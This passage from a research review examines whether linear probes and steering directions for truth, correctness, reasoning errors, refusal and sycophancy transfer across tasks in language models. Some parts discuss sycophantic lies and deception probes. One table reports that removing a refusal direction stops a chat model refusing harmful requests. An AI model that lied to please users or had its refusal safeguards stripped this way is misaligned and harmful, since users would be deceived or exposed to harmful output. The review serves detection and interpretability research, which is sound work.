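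The same reasoning helps explain why Liu and colleagues could call their truthfulness direction universal. Training on 41 datasets gave the task-specific parts more chances to cancel out than training on six. None of their held-out tasks was mathematical, so they did not test the hardest transfer.

The labels differ too. Ying and colleagues mostly used simple statements that the model could recognise as true or false. But a model may represent its own wrong answer as true, in which case even a perfect truth probe would miss the mistake. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence for this from Chi and colleagues, who found that a model's internal states look the same whether it retrieves the right fact or the wrong one. A correctness probe then has to rely on signs of difficulty or hesitation, and there is less reason to expect these to look alike in trivia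 and algebra. A model could therefore have a fairly general direction for the truth of statements it can judge and much more domain-specific signals for its own mistakes.

### From trivia to arithmetic

Transfer from trivia reaches further than biology and word problems suggest. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained difference-of-means probes on TriviaQA and tested them on five other sets of questions. The probes read the last token of the question, so they could not use the answer. For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers on numerical summaries of the question text produced by a separate model, which plays much the same role as Garg's wording-only floor. The ranges cover six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

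| Test questions | AUROC of TriviaQA probe | AUROC of text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| New TriviaQA questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

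The text classifiers usually did slightly better than the probes on new trivia, but on arithmetic they lost most of their advantage over guessing, while the probes did very well. So the probes must have used information in the activations that the text classifiers had not learned from trivia.

The arithmetic result also shows that the probe doesn't fail on all mathematics. A model can answer "What is 5 plus 2?" in one step, much as it recalls a capital city, while a word problem takes several. The probe may detect whether a question asks for something familiar, which would work for famous people and small sums but reveal little about a chain of calculations. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" usually scored even lower than those it answered wrongly, which is another sign that the probe detects familiarity.

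About 2,560 training questions worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000, and scores on the word problems in GSM8K stayed near chance at every training size tested. Probes trained on narrower datasets transferred less reliably than those trained on TriviaQA, probably because a varied set contains fewer shortcuts. Llama 3.3 70B had the most pairs of datasets with good transfer, but it was the only model of that size in the study.

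A model's activations contain information about whether it will solve a mathematical problem. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for mathematics and coding problems on activations from before the model began its answer. The AUROCs were 0.64 to 0.85 for mathematics and 0.67 to 0.91 for code. The trivia probes therefore probably failed on word problems because they used the wrong direction, not because the activations lacked the information. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer between mathematics and code, so their probes may be just as specific as those trained on trivia.

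The signal seems to weaken when a model reasons for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of mathematical problems solved from 87% to 92%, but the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. That average includes a set of only 30 competition problems, of which the model missed two at high effort, so part of the drop could be noise. In a larger test with almost 3,000 problems, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. The decline makes sense if success depends more on reasoning that the model has not yet done when the probe reads it.

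### Clusters of tasks and signals that travel

Tests on more datasets suggest that probes can transfer within groups of related tasks. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes on 16 datasets covering facts, lists, science, commonsense, mathematics and code. Most probes did little better than chance outside their own dataset, and the cosines between them were often near zero. But the probes for three sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K, ASDiv and SVAMP, worked on one another's data, sometimes as well as on their own. The factual datasets formed a similar group. The model may therefore represent mathematical difficulty in a way that several datasets share, so a probe's failure to transfer from trivia to GSM8K doesn't prove that it learned only the quirks of one dataset.

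These scores are accuracies, so some of the failures may come from badly placed thresholds. Accuracies are also hard to compare across datasets. If the model answers 80% of a dataset's questions incorrectly, a probe can be 80% accurate by always predicting that the model is wrong.

Model size made little difference, but probes transferred better between datasets after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Cohen and colleagues also report that instruction tuning makes correctness easier to predict within a dataset. This is true for Llama-3.1-8B, where the average best-layer accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.73, but not for Qwen3-14B, where it stayed at 0.72. Instruction tuning may make uncertainty more general, but it has the opposite effect on sycophancy, which Ying and colleagues found to be further from other falsehoods in chat models than in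 base models.

Another way to improve transfer is to train the probe on compressed features instead of raw activations. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets, grouped into short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Within a dataset, raw activations and measures of the model's attention were among the best inputs, even with a linear probe and a few hundred labelled examples. All the probes did worse on new datasets, and especially on new question formats, but raw activations lost most of their advantage. Compressed features, such as the ten highest next-token probabilities or a measure of how widely the model's activations are spread, transferred better.

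The compressed features probably transfer because they discard most information about the question's topic. Ten sorted probabilities can show that two answers are about equally likely, but not whether those answers are names or numbers, so a probe has little opportunity to learn topic-specific patterns, such as that the model is often wrong about obscure athletes. More flexible probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, which fits this explanation. However, the compressed features mostly describe how uncertain the model's output is, so they may not distinguish confident wrong answers from confident right ones.

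When Ha and Vo added output probabilities to the activations, transfer usually improved but sometimes got worse. In some of the failures, the classifier gave the probabilities too little weight compared with the thousands of activation entries that were more useful in training.

Srey and colleagues also trained probes on all seven datasets and applied them to individual claims in longer texts, such as biographies and descriptions of landmarks. The probes using compressed features kept some ability to find false claims without labels from the new texts. On average they were about as good as methods that need no training, but some were near chance on particular subjects, so even a feature that transfers relatively well doesn't give a dependable detector everywhere.

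### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A correctness probe might work by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything specific to the model answering them. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by predicting one model's mistakes from another model's activations. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models the same questions. To predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Qwen's activations and another on Gemma's. The first probe should do better if Qwen's activations contain information about its own success that Gemma's lack.

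On the full datasets it generally didn't. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that Gemma will succeed is usually a sign that Qwen will too. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, without retraining the probes.

On the factual questions among these, a model's own activations gave a small advantage. In TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, they raised AUROC by an average of 0.015 to 0.034 over layers across four models, including the larger Qwen3-32B. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, as we might expect if it reflects whether the model has recalled the fact. In mathematics, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage, and on one dataset the other model's activations were often better.

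Even the small advantage on factual questions may overstate how much private information a model has about its own success. A probe trained on Gemma's activations to predict Qwen's success could learn to use Gemma's private information about its own success, because this usually predicts Qwen's success too. On the selected questions, that signal always points the wrong way, so part of the gap could come from the signal making the other model's probe less accurate. This would still mean that some model has private information about its success, but not necessarily the model whose answers the probe is predicting.

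Lugoloobi and colleagues found that models represent a notion of difficulty distinct from the human one. Probes predicted how hard students had found competition problems with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Yet the probes trained on the model's success predicted its failures better than the human difficulty ratings did. This can be reconciled with the result for mathematics if language models resemble one another more than they resemble students in which problems are hard for them. A probe can improve on human ratings by detecting what is hard for language models in general, which another model's activations would also reveal.

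Other comparisons suggest that activations add little to what simpler predictors provide. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in small models, a probe predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. The paper contrasts this with refusal, which the activations must encode because it is the model's own decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it.

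Adding activations to an error detector helps less when its other inputs already predict errors well. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that used information from the model's output. On a task where an answer was right if an identifier existed in a fixed database, the AUROC rose by only 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 on Qwen, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06.

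Comparing several answers to the same question fully controls for difficulty, since the question is equally hard each time. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Activations from early in the reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, added little to predictions of correctness across different questions once the baseline included difficulty. But they helped distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

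That comparison also removes the question content that the difference of means, $\operatorname{mean}_{\text{right}} f_j - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{wrong}} f_j$, normally picks up, provided each question contributes equally to both averages. If directions found this way transferred from trivia to word problems, the poor transfer of ordinary correctness probes would probably reflect differences in what makes the questions hard. If they still failed to transfer, that would be much stronger evidence that models represent their own mistakes differently in each task.

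## Error detection: faults in the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can trace a mistake to a particular step. A probe that reads the activations during the reasoning could in principle catch the mistake as it happens, but what it detects depends heavily on what researchers label as an error.

### Three labels for the same mistake

Suppose a shop sells 27 red pens and 36 blue pens at 2 euros each, and a model has to calculate the total sales. The right answer is 126 euros. The last column gives invented probabilities that the model would still reach this answer if it continued afresh from that point.

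| Step | Correct in itself? | Chance of a right answer from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "27 + 36 = 53" | No | 0.80 |
| 2. "Checking: 27 + 36 = 63" | Yes | 0.90 |
| 3. "Each pen costs 3 euros" | No | 0.05 |
| 4. "63 × 3 = 189, so the answer is 189" | Yes, as a calculation | 0 |

Labels for wrong steps apply to steps 1 and 3. A final-answer label treats the whole attempt as a failure, including the correct steps. The label for the decisive step, after which recovery becomes unlikely, applies only to step 3.

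Final-answer labels, the kind that correctness probes use, are the cheapest. But Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show that the best a probe trained on them can do after step $t$ is to estimate

$$P(\text{final answer right}\mid h_1,\dots,h_t)$$

where $h_1,\dots,h_t$ are the activations from the steps so far. Before the model has made a mistake, this is only a forecast, and the difficulty of the problem may be the best guide to it. Difficulty is less useful to a probe trained on wrong steps, as long as the right and wrong steps come from the same problems.

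Researchers can get exact labels for wrong steps by planting the errors. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) did this with 500 generated mathematics problems, replacing single steps with wrong results, such as a total that was off by one. But the model did not write these errors itself, so a probe may learn to recognise text that the model would not have produced.

### From bare sums to word problems

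The clearest transfer result uses labels that mark wrong steps, and comes from *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025). The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and read its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. The model got only about 1% of these sums wrong, almost always in the hundreds digit, so the researchers built a balanced set of right and wrong answers and focused on that digit.

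They trained one probe to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. An ordinary linear regression failed because the model arranges digits roughly in a circle. A circular probe projects the activation $x$ onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, much as one reads the hour from a clock:

$$\hat{y}=\frac{10}{2\pi}\,\operatorname{atan2}\left(w_1^{\top}x,\;w_2^{\top}x\right)$$

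Both digits could be recovered from late layers with about 90% accuracy or more, even though the model's answer was often wrong. Disagreement between the two predictions signals an error. Most detectors based on this idea were more than 90% accurate, as was a small neural network trained directly on correctness.

Sun and colleagues then applied the detectors unchanged to addition steps in GSM8K word problems. Accuracy reached about 85%, close to that of detectors trained on the word problems themselves. The signal therefore generalizes from bare sums to sums inside a longer argument. But the model had to write each step as an equation in a fixed template, so the text just before the equals sign barely changed. When the model reasoned in ordinary prose, the best detector was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests covered little beyond addition and used only two models, each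 with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

The detectors may transfer because the model does the same calculation in both settings. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that arithmetic in symbols, words and code uses a shared set of neurons. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer from a matching problem in another format corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. Arithmetic-error probes might therefore work on sums in code too, though this experiment did not test probes.

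This kind of detector compares two digits, so it has no obvious counterpart outside arithmetic. It also isn't a linear probe for "error", so its success doesn't show that the model has an error direction.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) found much weaker transfer to the same word problems. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they mapped which internal features influenced each reasoning step in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a classifier on properties of the resulting graph. When trained on arithmetic expressions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 on new expressions but only 0.57 on GSM8K, compared with 0.70 for a classifier trained on GSM8K. The methods differed, but differences in the errors probably also explain much of the contrast with Sun and colleagues' result. Sun and colleagues tested only addition steps, whereas a step in an ordinary word problem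 can also be wrong because the model misread the question or chose the wrong operation.

### From mathematics to science questions

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's final answer was correct from its activations at the last token of its reasoning. The training set was 100 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. On 200 other problems, the AUROC was 0.956 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.72 to 0.85 for the four other models tested this way. For four more models, including one with 72 billion parameters, they reported only cross-validation scores on the 100 training problems, and they had used those same scores to choose the layer.

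After only the first step, the probe on Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the text of that step. The researchers conclude that the model conceals an awareness of its error. However, the activations also contain information about the question, which the text classifier was not given, so the probe may have done better because it had more information about how hard the problem was.

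Their own check suggests that difficulty matters a great deal. They generated five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In the four models they tabulate, the wrong attempts scored 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUROCs would be only about 0.54 to 0.69. These figures are rough because each model had just 13 to 24 problems with both right and wrong attempts, but they are far below 0.956.

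The probes transferred poorly to ARC's science questions, which the paper uses to test commonsense reasoning:

| Model | Trained on MATH, tested on ARC | Trained on ARC, cross-validated | Trained on ARC, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Yuan and colleagues infer that errors lie along different directions in the two domains. The 7B result fits this, but on the smaller model the probe trained on ARC did no better on held-out questions than the one trained on mathematics, so there was hardly any signal to transfer.

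### Attempts to correct the errors

If a probe's direction helped cause mistakes, removing it should improve accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tried this at several strengths, but accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered it by 6 points on the 3B model. Blending in activations from a correct attempt was worse, and an equal mix reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 0%. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal.

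The blending result is weak evidence for this, because blending wrecked the model's output. The steering result makes sense if the probe mostly detects difficulty, since removing the sign that a problem is hard does not make it easier. That would also explain why the probe did poorly when the researchers used it to pick the best of 12 attempts at the same problem, because the difficulty is the same for every attempt. The 3B model was right 62% of the time with the probe's picks, compared with 75% for the most common answer.

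Corrections that target a particular mistake have worked in isolated cases. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues studied a model that, when evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), correctly computed 5 + 9 as 14 but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. When they switched off one feature associated with multiplication, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. This change addresses the cause of one error, and it would presumably produce a wrong answer in a problem where multiplication was the correct next step.

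A larger experiment also found that the helpful direction differs from question to question. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run where it had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly. Using these labels to build a separate direction for each question raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%, but averaging the directions within a task left it at 46%. Building the directions required the answer key, so the method can't correct errors on new questions.

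### Kinds of failure and the decisive step

Subhnil and colleagues examined what a final-answer probe overlooks. They restarted Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters from many points in their reasoning on hard mathematics problems and counted how often the new continuations succeeded. Let $V_t$ be the chance of success from step $t$. The best chance still to come is

$$V_t^{*}=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}$$

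and the decisive step is the first at which $V_t^{*}$ falls to 0.1 or below. This gives three kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Chance of recovery | Share missed by the final-answer probe, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0.1 or less from the start | About 80% |
| Decisive-step failure | Falls to 0.1 or less partway through | 81% |
| Near miss | Above 0.1 throughout | 47% |

A miss here is a wrong answer that the probe rated at least 50% likely to be right. The probe was a small transformer that read activations from all the steps. Perhaps it caught more near misses because the model still showed signs of hesitation, whereas after a decisive mistake the model may follow the wrong path quite consistently.

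A second probe, trained on the success rates of the restarts, ranked the two kinds of error in the opposite order. The first probe rated a random decisive-step failure as more likely to be correct than a random near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The probes also differed in design, so their training labels may not fully explain the reversal. But the same activations can support opposite rankings, which makes it hard to speak of a single error signal even within mathematics.

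Finding the decisive step was harder still. This step usually came about 70% to 75% of the way through the reasoning, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the length. On the 4B model, a probe trained to locate the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes beat it in one of two configurations, so the activations may contain some information about the location. The labels came from as few as four restarts per point, and many of the stored activations came from a token near the intended one. Either problem could have hidden a better result.

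Features of the text predicted the final answer almost as well as the probe did. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, while a classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

### Between mathematics and logic

Reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought, often reach several answers before settling on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled each intermediate answer as right or wrong and trained probes, many of them linear, at the points where the answers appeared. The table gives AUROCs for a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. AIME is a mathematics competition, and KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

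| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Transfer from mathematics to logic looks poor, but even the probe trained on logic scored only 0.67 on logic. The logic probe ranked mathematical answers well. Transfer was better both ways on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 0.72 to 0.73 from mathematics to logic and 0.83 to 0.91 from logic to mathematics. But on QwQ, also a 32B model, a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K.

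The logic probe's probabilities transferred less well than its rankings. On Llama 8B, the probabilities differed from the actual share of right answers by an average of 17 to 31 percentage points on the mathematics sets, compared with 7 points on logic.

These are the best results for an error signal that crosses subjects, but Zhang and colleagues did not report a text-only baseline. A model that has found the right answer may repeat it after each check, in both logic and mathematics, and a probe could detect this repetition. Part of the checking mechanism may still be widely shared. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop a model trained on one number puzzle from verifying its answers, and that a general reasoning model had similar components.

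Mehrafarin and Konstas made the widest comparison, covering 25 reasoning tasks. Their probes predicted whether an inserted activation would lead to the right answer, which is closer to detecting that the answer is present than to detecting a fault. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84 within a task, 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between types. Transfer was above chance for nearly every pair of tasks, but the AUROC between arithmetic and the other types was only 0.55 to 0.63. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked how probe scores changed during the reasoning and found that this information carried over between categories of problem but generally not between two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH.

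### Code and tool use

The evidence is limited because none of these studies trained an error probe on mathematics and tested it on code or on tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to another program).

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on some kinds of tool-call error, such as a wrong value or a missing argument, and tested them on others, such as an invented tool name. The probes' AUROC was above 0.75 for many models and higher for the largest ones. The researchers take this as a sign of a general representation of incorrect tool calls.

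A simpler cue, the tool's programming language, could account for much of this result. The paper reports that Llama-3.3-70B made 54 of its 79 errors on Java and JavaScript tools, although these were only a fifth of the test. A rule that flagged every call to those tools would have an AUROC of 0.77 while ignoring whether the call was correct. Transfer to a second dataset is better evidence of error detection, because that dataset contains only Python tools. In models with about 8 billion parameters, probes for wrong values reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 when trained on either dataset and tested on the other.

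Tool-error probes may not be worth using in every setting. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) found that a simple measure of uncertainty in the model's output did at least as well.

### How general the error signal is

A model may well have an internal signal that something is wrong, but the evidence for a task-independent one is modest. The most accurate detectors depend on details of the task, such as the two digits in an addition. Signals that generalize more broadly are weaker, and they seem to track whether the attempt will probably fail more than whether a particular step is wrong. Some of that broader signal comes from the difficulty of the problem and some from habits of wording, and no one has yet measured how much would remain across subjects with both removed. The strongest reason to think some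 would remain is the transfer from logic to mathematics in reasoning models.

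## Why some properties share a direction and others split

Refusal directions carry over between languages and truth directions between subjects, but a correctness probe trained on trivia hardly works on word problems. Most explanations for such differences fit into one formula. Suppose that, apart from random variation, the activation on an example from domain $d$ is

$$h = m_d + y\,(g + s_d)$$

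Here $y$ is $+1$ if the example has the property and $-1$ if it doesn't, $m_d$ is the domain's average activation, $g$ is the part of the property that all domains share, and $s_d$ is the part specific to domain $d$. A difference-of-means probe trained on domain A then has a gap in domain B of

$$4\,(g+s_A)^{\top}(g+s_B)$$

Some explanations concern why training would produce a shared part $g$, and others concern what $s_d$ contains and whether it is related to the property.

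### Similar outputs

Most refusals start with similar words, such as "I can't", so anything that leads a model to refuse must eventually make those words more likely. The simplest way to do this is for every reason to refuse to feed into one direction just before the reply. If models work this way, a property should look more general close to the output, and properties with no typical output, such as having made a mistake, should look more domain-specific. Refusal fits this well, because Zhao, Huang and colleagues and Joad and colleagues both found similarities between different refusals just before the reply.

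Du and colleagues provide evidence that training on outputs shapes the direction. They found refusal directions in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, in an intermediate version trained only to imitate example replies, and in the finished chat model. They then tried all three directions on the finished model:

| Direction found in | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
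|---|---|---|
| No change made | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| Intermediate model | 36% | 98% |
| Finished chat model | 1% | 100% |

The refusal direction extracted from the base model barely worked, but the model may still have had a better one. It refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests probably reflected harm more than refusal. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction worked on the base model, so post-training may strengthen a pathway that already exists.

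Over-refusal is the obvious challenge to this explanation. An over-refusal uses the same words as a correct refusal, yet Maskey and colleagues found that the over-refusal direction in Llama varied with the task. In Gemma, however, the over-refusal and correct-refusal directions nearly coincided, and the correct-refusal direction may include a harmfulness component that lowers the cosine similarity between the two. The evidence against the explanation would be stronger if the directions still differed just before the reply after researchers removed that component.

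However, similar outputs can't be the only source of shared directions, because truth probes transfer between statements that the model processes without writing a reply.

### One label, several variables

The word "lie" covers statements that are false, that the model believes to be false, or that go against what the user expects. These usually coincide, but not in the datasets of Ying and colleagues:

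| Dataset | Reply that contradicts the model's belief | Reply that goes against the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts | The lie | The lie |
| Sycophantic lies | The lie | Neither |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The honest reply | The lie |

If a model represents both variables, a probe learns whatever mixture of the two best predicts its training labels, so it can score below chance on another dataset. This doesn't explain why probes for ordinary facts barely beat chance on sycophantic lies. Such a lie contradicts the model's earlier answer, so these probes should detect it.

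The user's credentials may have led the model to stop representing the new answer as false. Pandey's probes for users' mistakes transferred well to false statements in most of the models tested, which is evidence against this explanation. Perhaps the model instead had low confidence in the answers it abandoned, and so represented neither the old answer nor the new one clearly as true or false.

The label "sycophancy" itself covers more than one behaviour. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes between echoing a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. If a user says the answer is 5 when it is 6, the reply "You are fantastic, it's 5" both echoes the claim and praises the user. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a steering direction built from sycophantic examples captured agreement in general. Steering with it also made the model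 agree less with correct statements of fact, by 30% under neutral wording and 3% under casual wording.

The remedy is to label each variable separately, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues did with harm and refusal.

### Storage relative to the task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues suggested that correctness probes fail to transfer because activations cluster by task. Maskey and colleagues describe a similar pattern for over-refusals, which sat inside the cluster for their task instead of forming their own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the silhouette score for separating five tasks peaked at 0.45 in layer 12, while the score for separating refused from answered prompts within a task never rose above 0.17.

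But clusters are differences in $m_d$, which don't change the gap. The task must therefore change $s_d$ as well, for example because the model represents a wrong translation differently from a wrong sum.

An experiment on weekdays shows that a context can move activations a long way without rotating them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that language models place the seven days of the week roughly on a circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took thousands of short web page excerpts that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Different contexts shifted all seven activations together but did not rotate them around the circle. The model therefore seems to store the day in the same way relative to each context.

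Truth behaves much as weekdays do across subjects, although weekdays may be an unusually tidy concept. Correctness is the property most likely to be stored in a way that depends on the task, but tasks may differ in their signs of difficulty rather than in how the model represents mistakes.

### Shortcuts in the training set

A probe can also miss a shared direction because its training examples contain something easier to detect. More varied training data should then improve transfer to new domains, as it did when researchers added negated statements or more kinds of task to the training data for truth probes. The deception probe of Yoo and Skapars also seems to have relied on the wrong features. A language model rated how well components of the activations would generalise. It gave its top rating to three of the five components that helped with more than one target dataset, but to only one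 of the five that the original probe relied on most.

The clearest evidence that the format of training examples can change a property's direction comes from steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed difference-of-means directions for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They presented the same questions in seven formats, which differed in whether the prompt included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. Across formats, directions for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Resampling a few hundred examples within one format gave cosines above 0.99, so chance variation can't explain the differences. Yet the directions from all seven formats steered about equally well on average.

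The formula shows how this could happen. If two directions share a part $g$ and have equally long specific parts at right angles, their cosine is

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

A cosine of 0.07 then means the specific part is about 3.6 times as long as the shared part. The model could still respond mainly to the shared part, and the cosine could mostly reflect the prompt format. The study's 36 datasets cover different behaviours, not different parts of refusal, although Maskey and colleagues cite it as evidence that refusal directions diverge across 36 categories.

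Steering moved about a third of the examples in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. It worked better when the differences between matching and non-matching answers pointed the same way across questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that steering fails when no single direction can approximate a behaviour's nonlinear representation. But the differences would also point different ways if the behaviour had one direction and the questions added a lot of irrelevant variation. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) supports this possibility. It found that spurious biases could contribute substantially to the effect of steering, and that steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model.

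Shortcuts are a less convincing explanation for the failure on sycophantic lies, because Ying and colleagues matched each lie closely with an honest reply.

### What helps a model predict text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so a shared direction may form only where it improves predictions. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a shared truth direction could form this way. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones.

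In their toy world, each training example is a sequence $x_1\,z_1\,x_2\,z_2$. The subjects $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for phrases such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and the attributes $z_1$ and $z_2$ stand for words such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject has exactly one right attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are right. Otherwise, the researchers draw both at random from the full list of attributes.

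Suppose a model has memorised all the right attributes. If it ignores whether $z_1$ was right, it can only give the right value of $z_2$ a probability of about $\rho$. If it checks $z_1$ first, it knows whether to rely on its memory for $z_2$. When the list of attributes is very long, this check reduces the average prediction error by

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is 1 bit at $\rho=0.5$, 0.72 at 0.8 and 0.08 at 0.99. At $\rho=1$ it is zero, because there are no falsehoods to detect.

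The simplest version of the model checks a statement by cancelling terms. For the subject, its attention layer adds the right attribute and subtracts the subject. For the attribute in the statement, it adds the matching subject and subtracts the attribute. These four terms cancel if the statement is true and all the weights are equal, but they all remain if it is false. The model then rescales the result to a fixed length, as transformers commonly do.

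This rescaling makes truth linearly readable. Suppose the rest of the activation is a vector of length 1, and each leftover term also has length 1 and is at right angles to everything else. After a true statement, the activation is just that vector. After a false one, the leftover terms increase the activation's length to $\sqrt{5}$, so rescaling shrinks the original vector to $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45. A probe along that vector reads 1 for both statements before rescaling, but 1 for true and 0.45 for false afterward. The shrinkage also lowers the model's confidence about the next attribute after a falsehood, which reduces its prediction error.

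The researchers also trained all the weights of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects and $\rho=0.99$. The model memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. The small saving of 0.08 bits may explain the delay. Raising $\rho$ lengthened the delay, and at $\rho=1$ truth never became linearly readable.

In this model, one direction works for all 512 subjects because it depends on whether anything is left over, not on which fact the statement concerns. One direction could well work across different relations too, such as birthplaces and currencies. But in their experiments with natural sentences, Ravfogel and colleagues trained on one relation at a time and left generalisation between relations to future work. Their model therefore shows why a truth direction might form, but not yet why the same direction should work for both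 geography and ethics.

The evidence for the assumption about real text is mixed. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, pairs of events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. However, this label marks events that the article says did not happen, so a true statement such as "the bomb did not explode" can describe one. An experiment on Llama 3 8B is more persuasive. The model gave the right answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after false sentences than after true ones, and adding the truth direction tended to raise it again even with the false sentences still present.

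If prediction is the main cause, kinds of falsehood that often appear together in text should share a direction. A conspiracy website may mix false history with false science, whereas flattery can appear in otherwise accurate text. This would fit the poor transfer between factual truth and sycophancy, but not the finding that transfer was better before post-training. It also fits the results for correctness, because pretraining text doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong. Researchers could test the idea by measuring which kinds of falsehood occur together in a training corpus and comparing the result with a transfer matrix.

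### What post-training joins and separates

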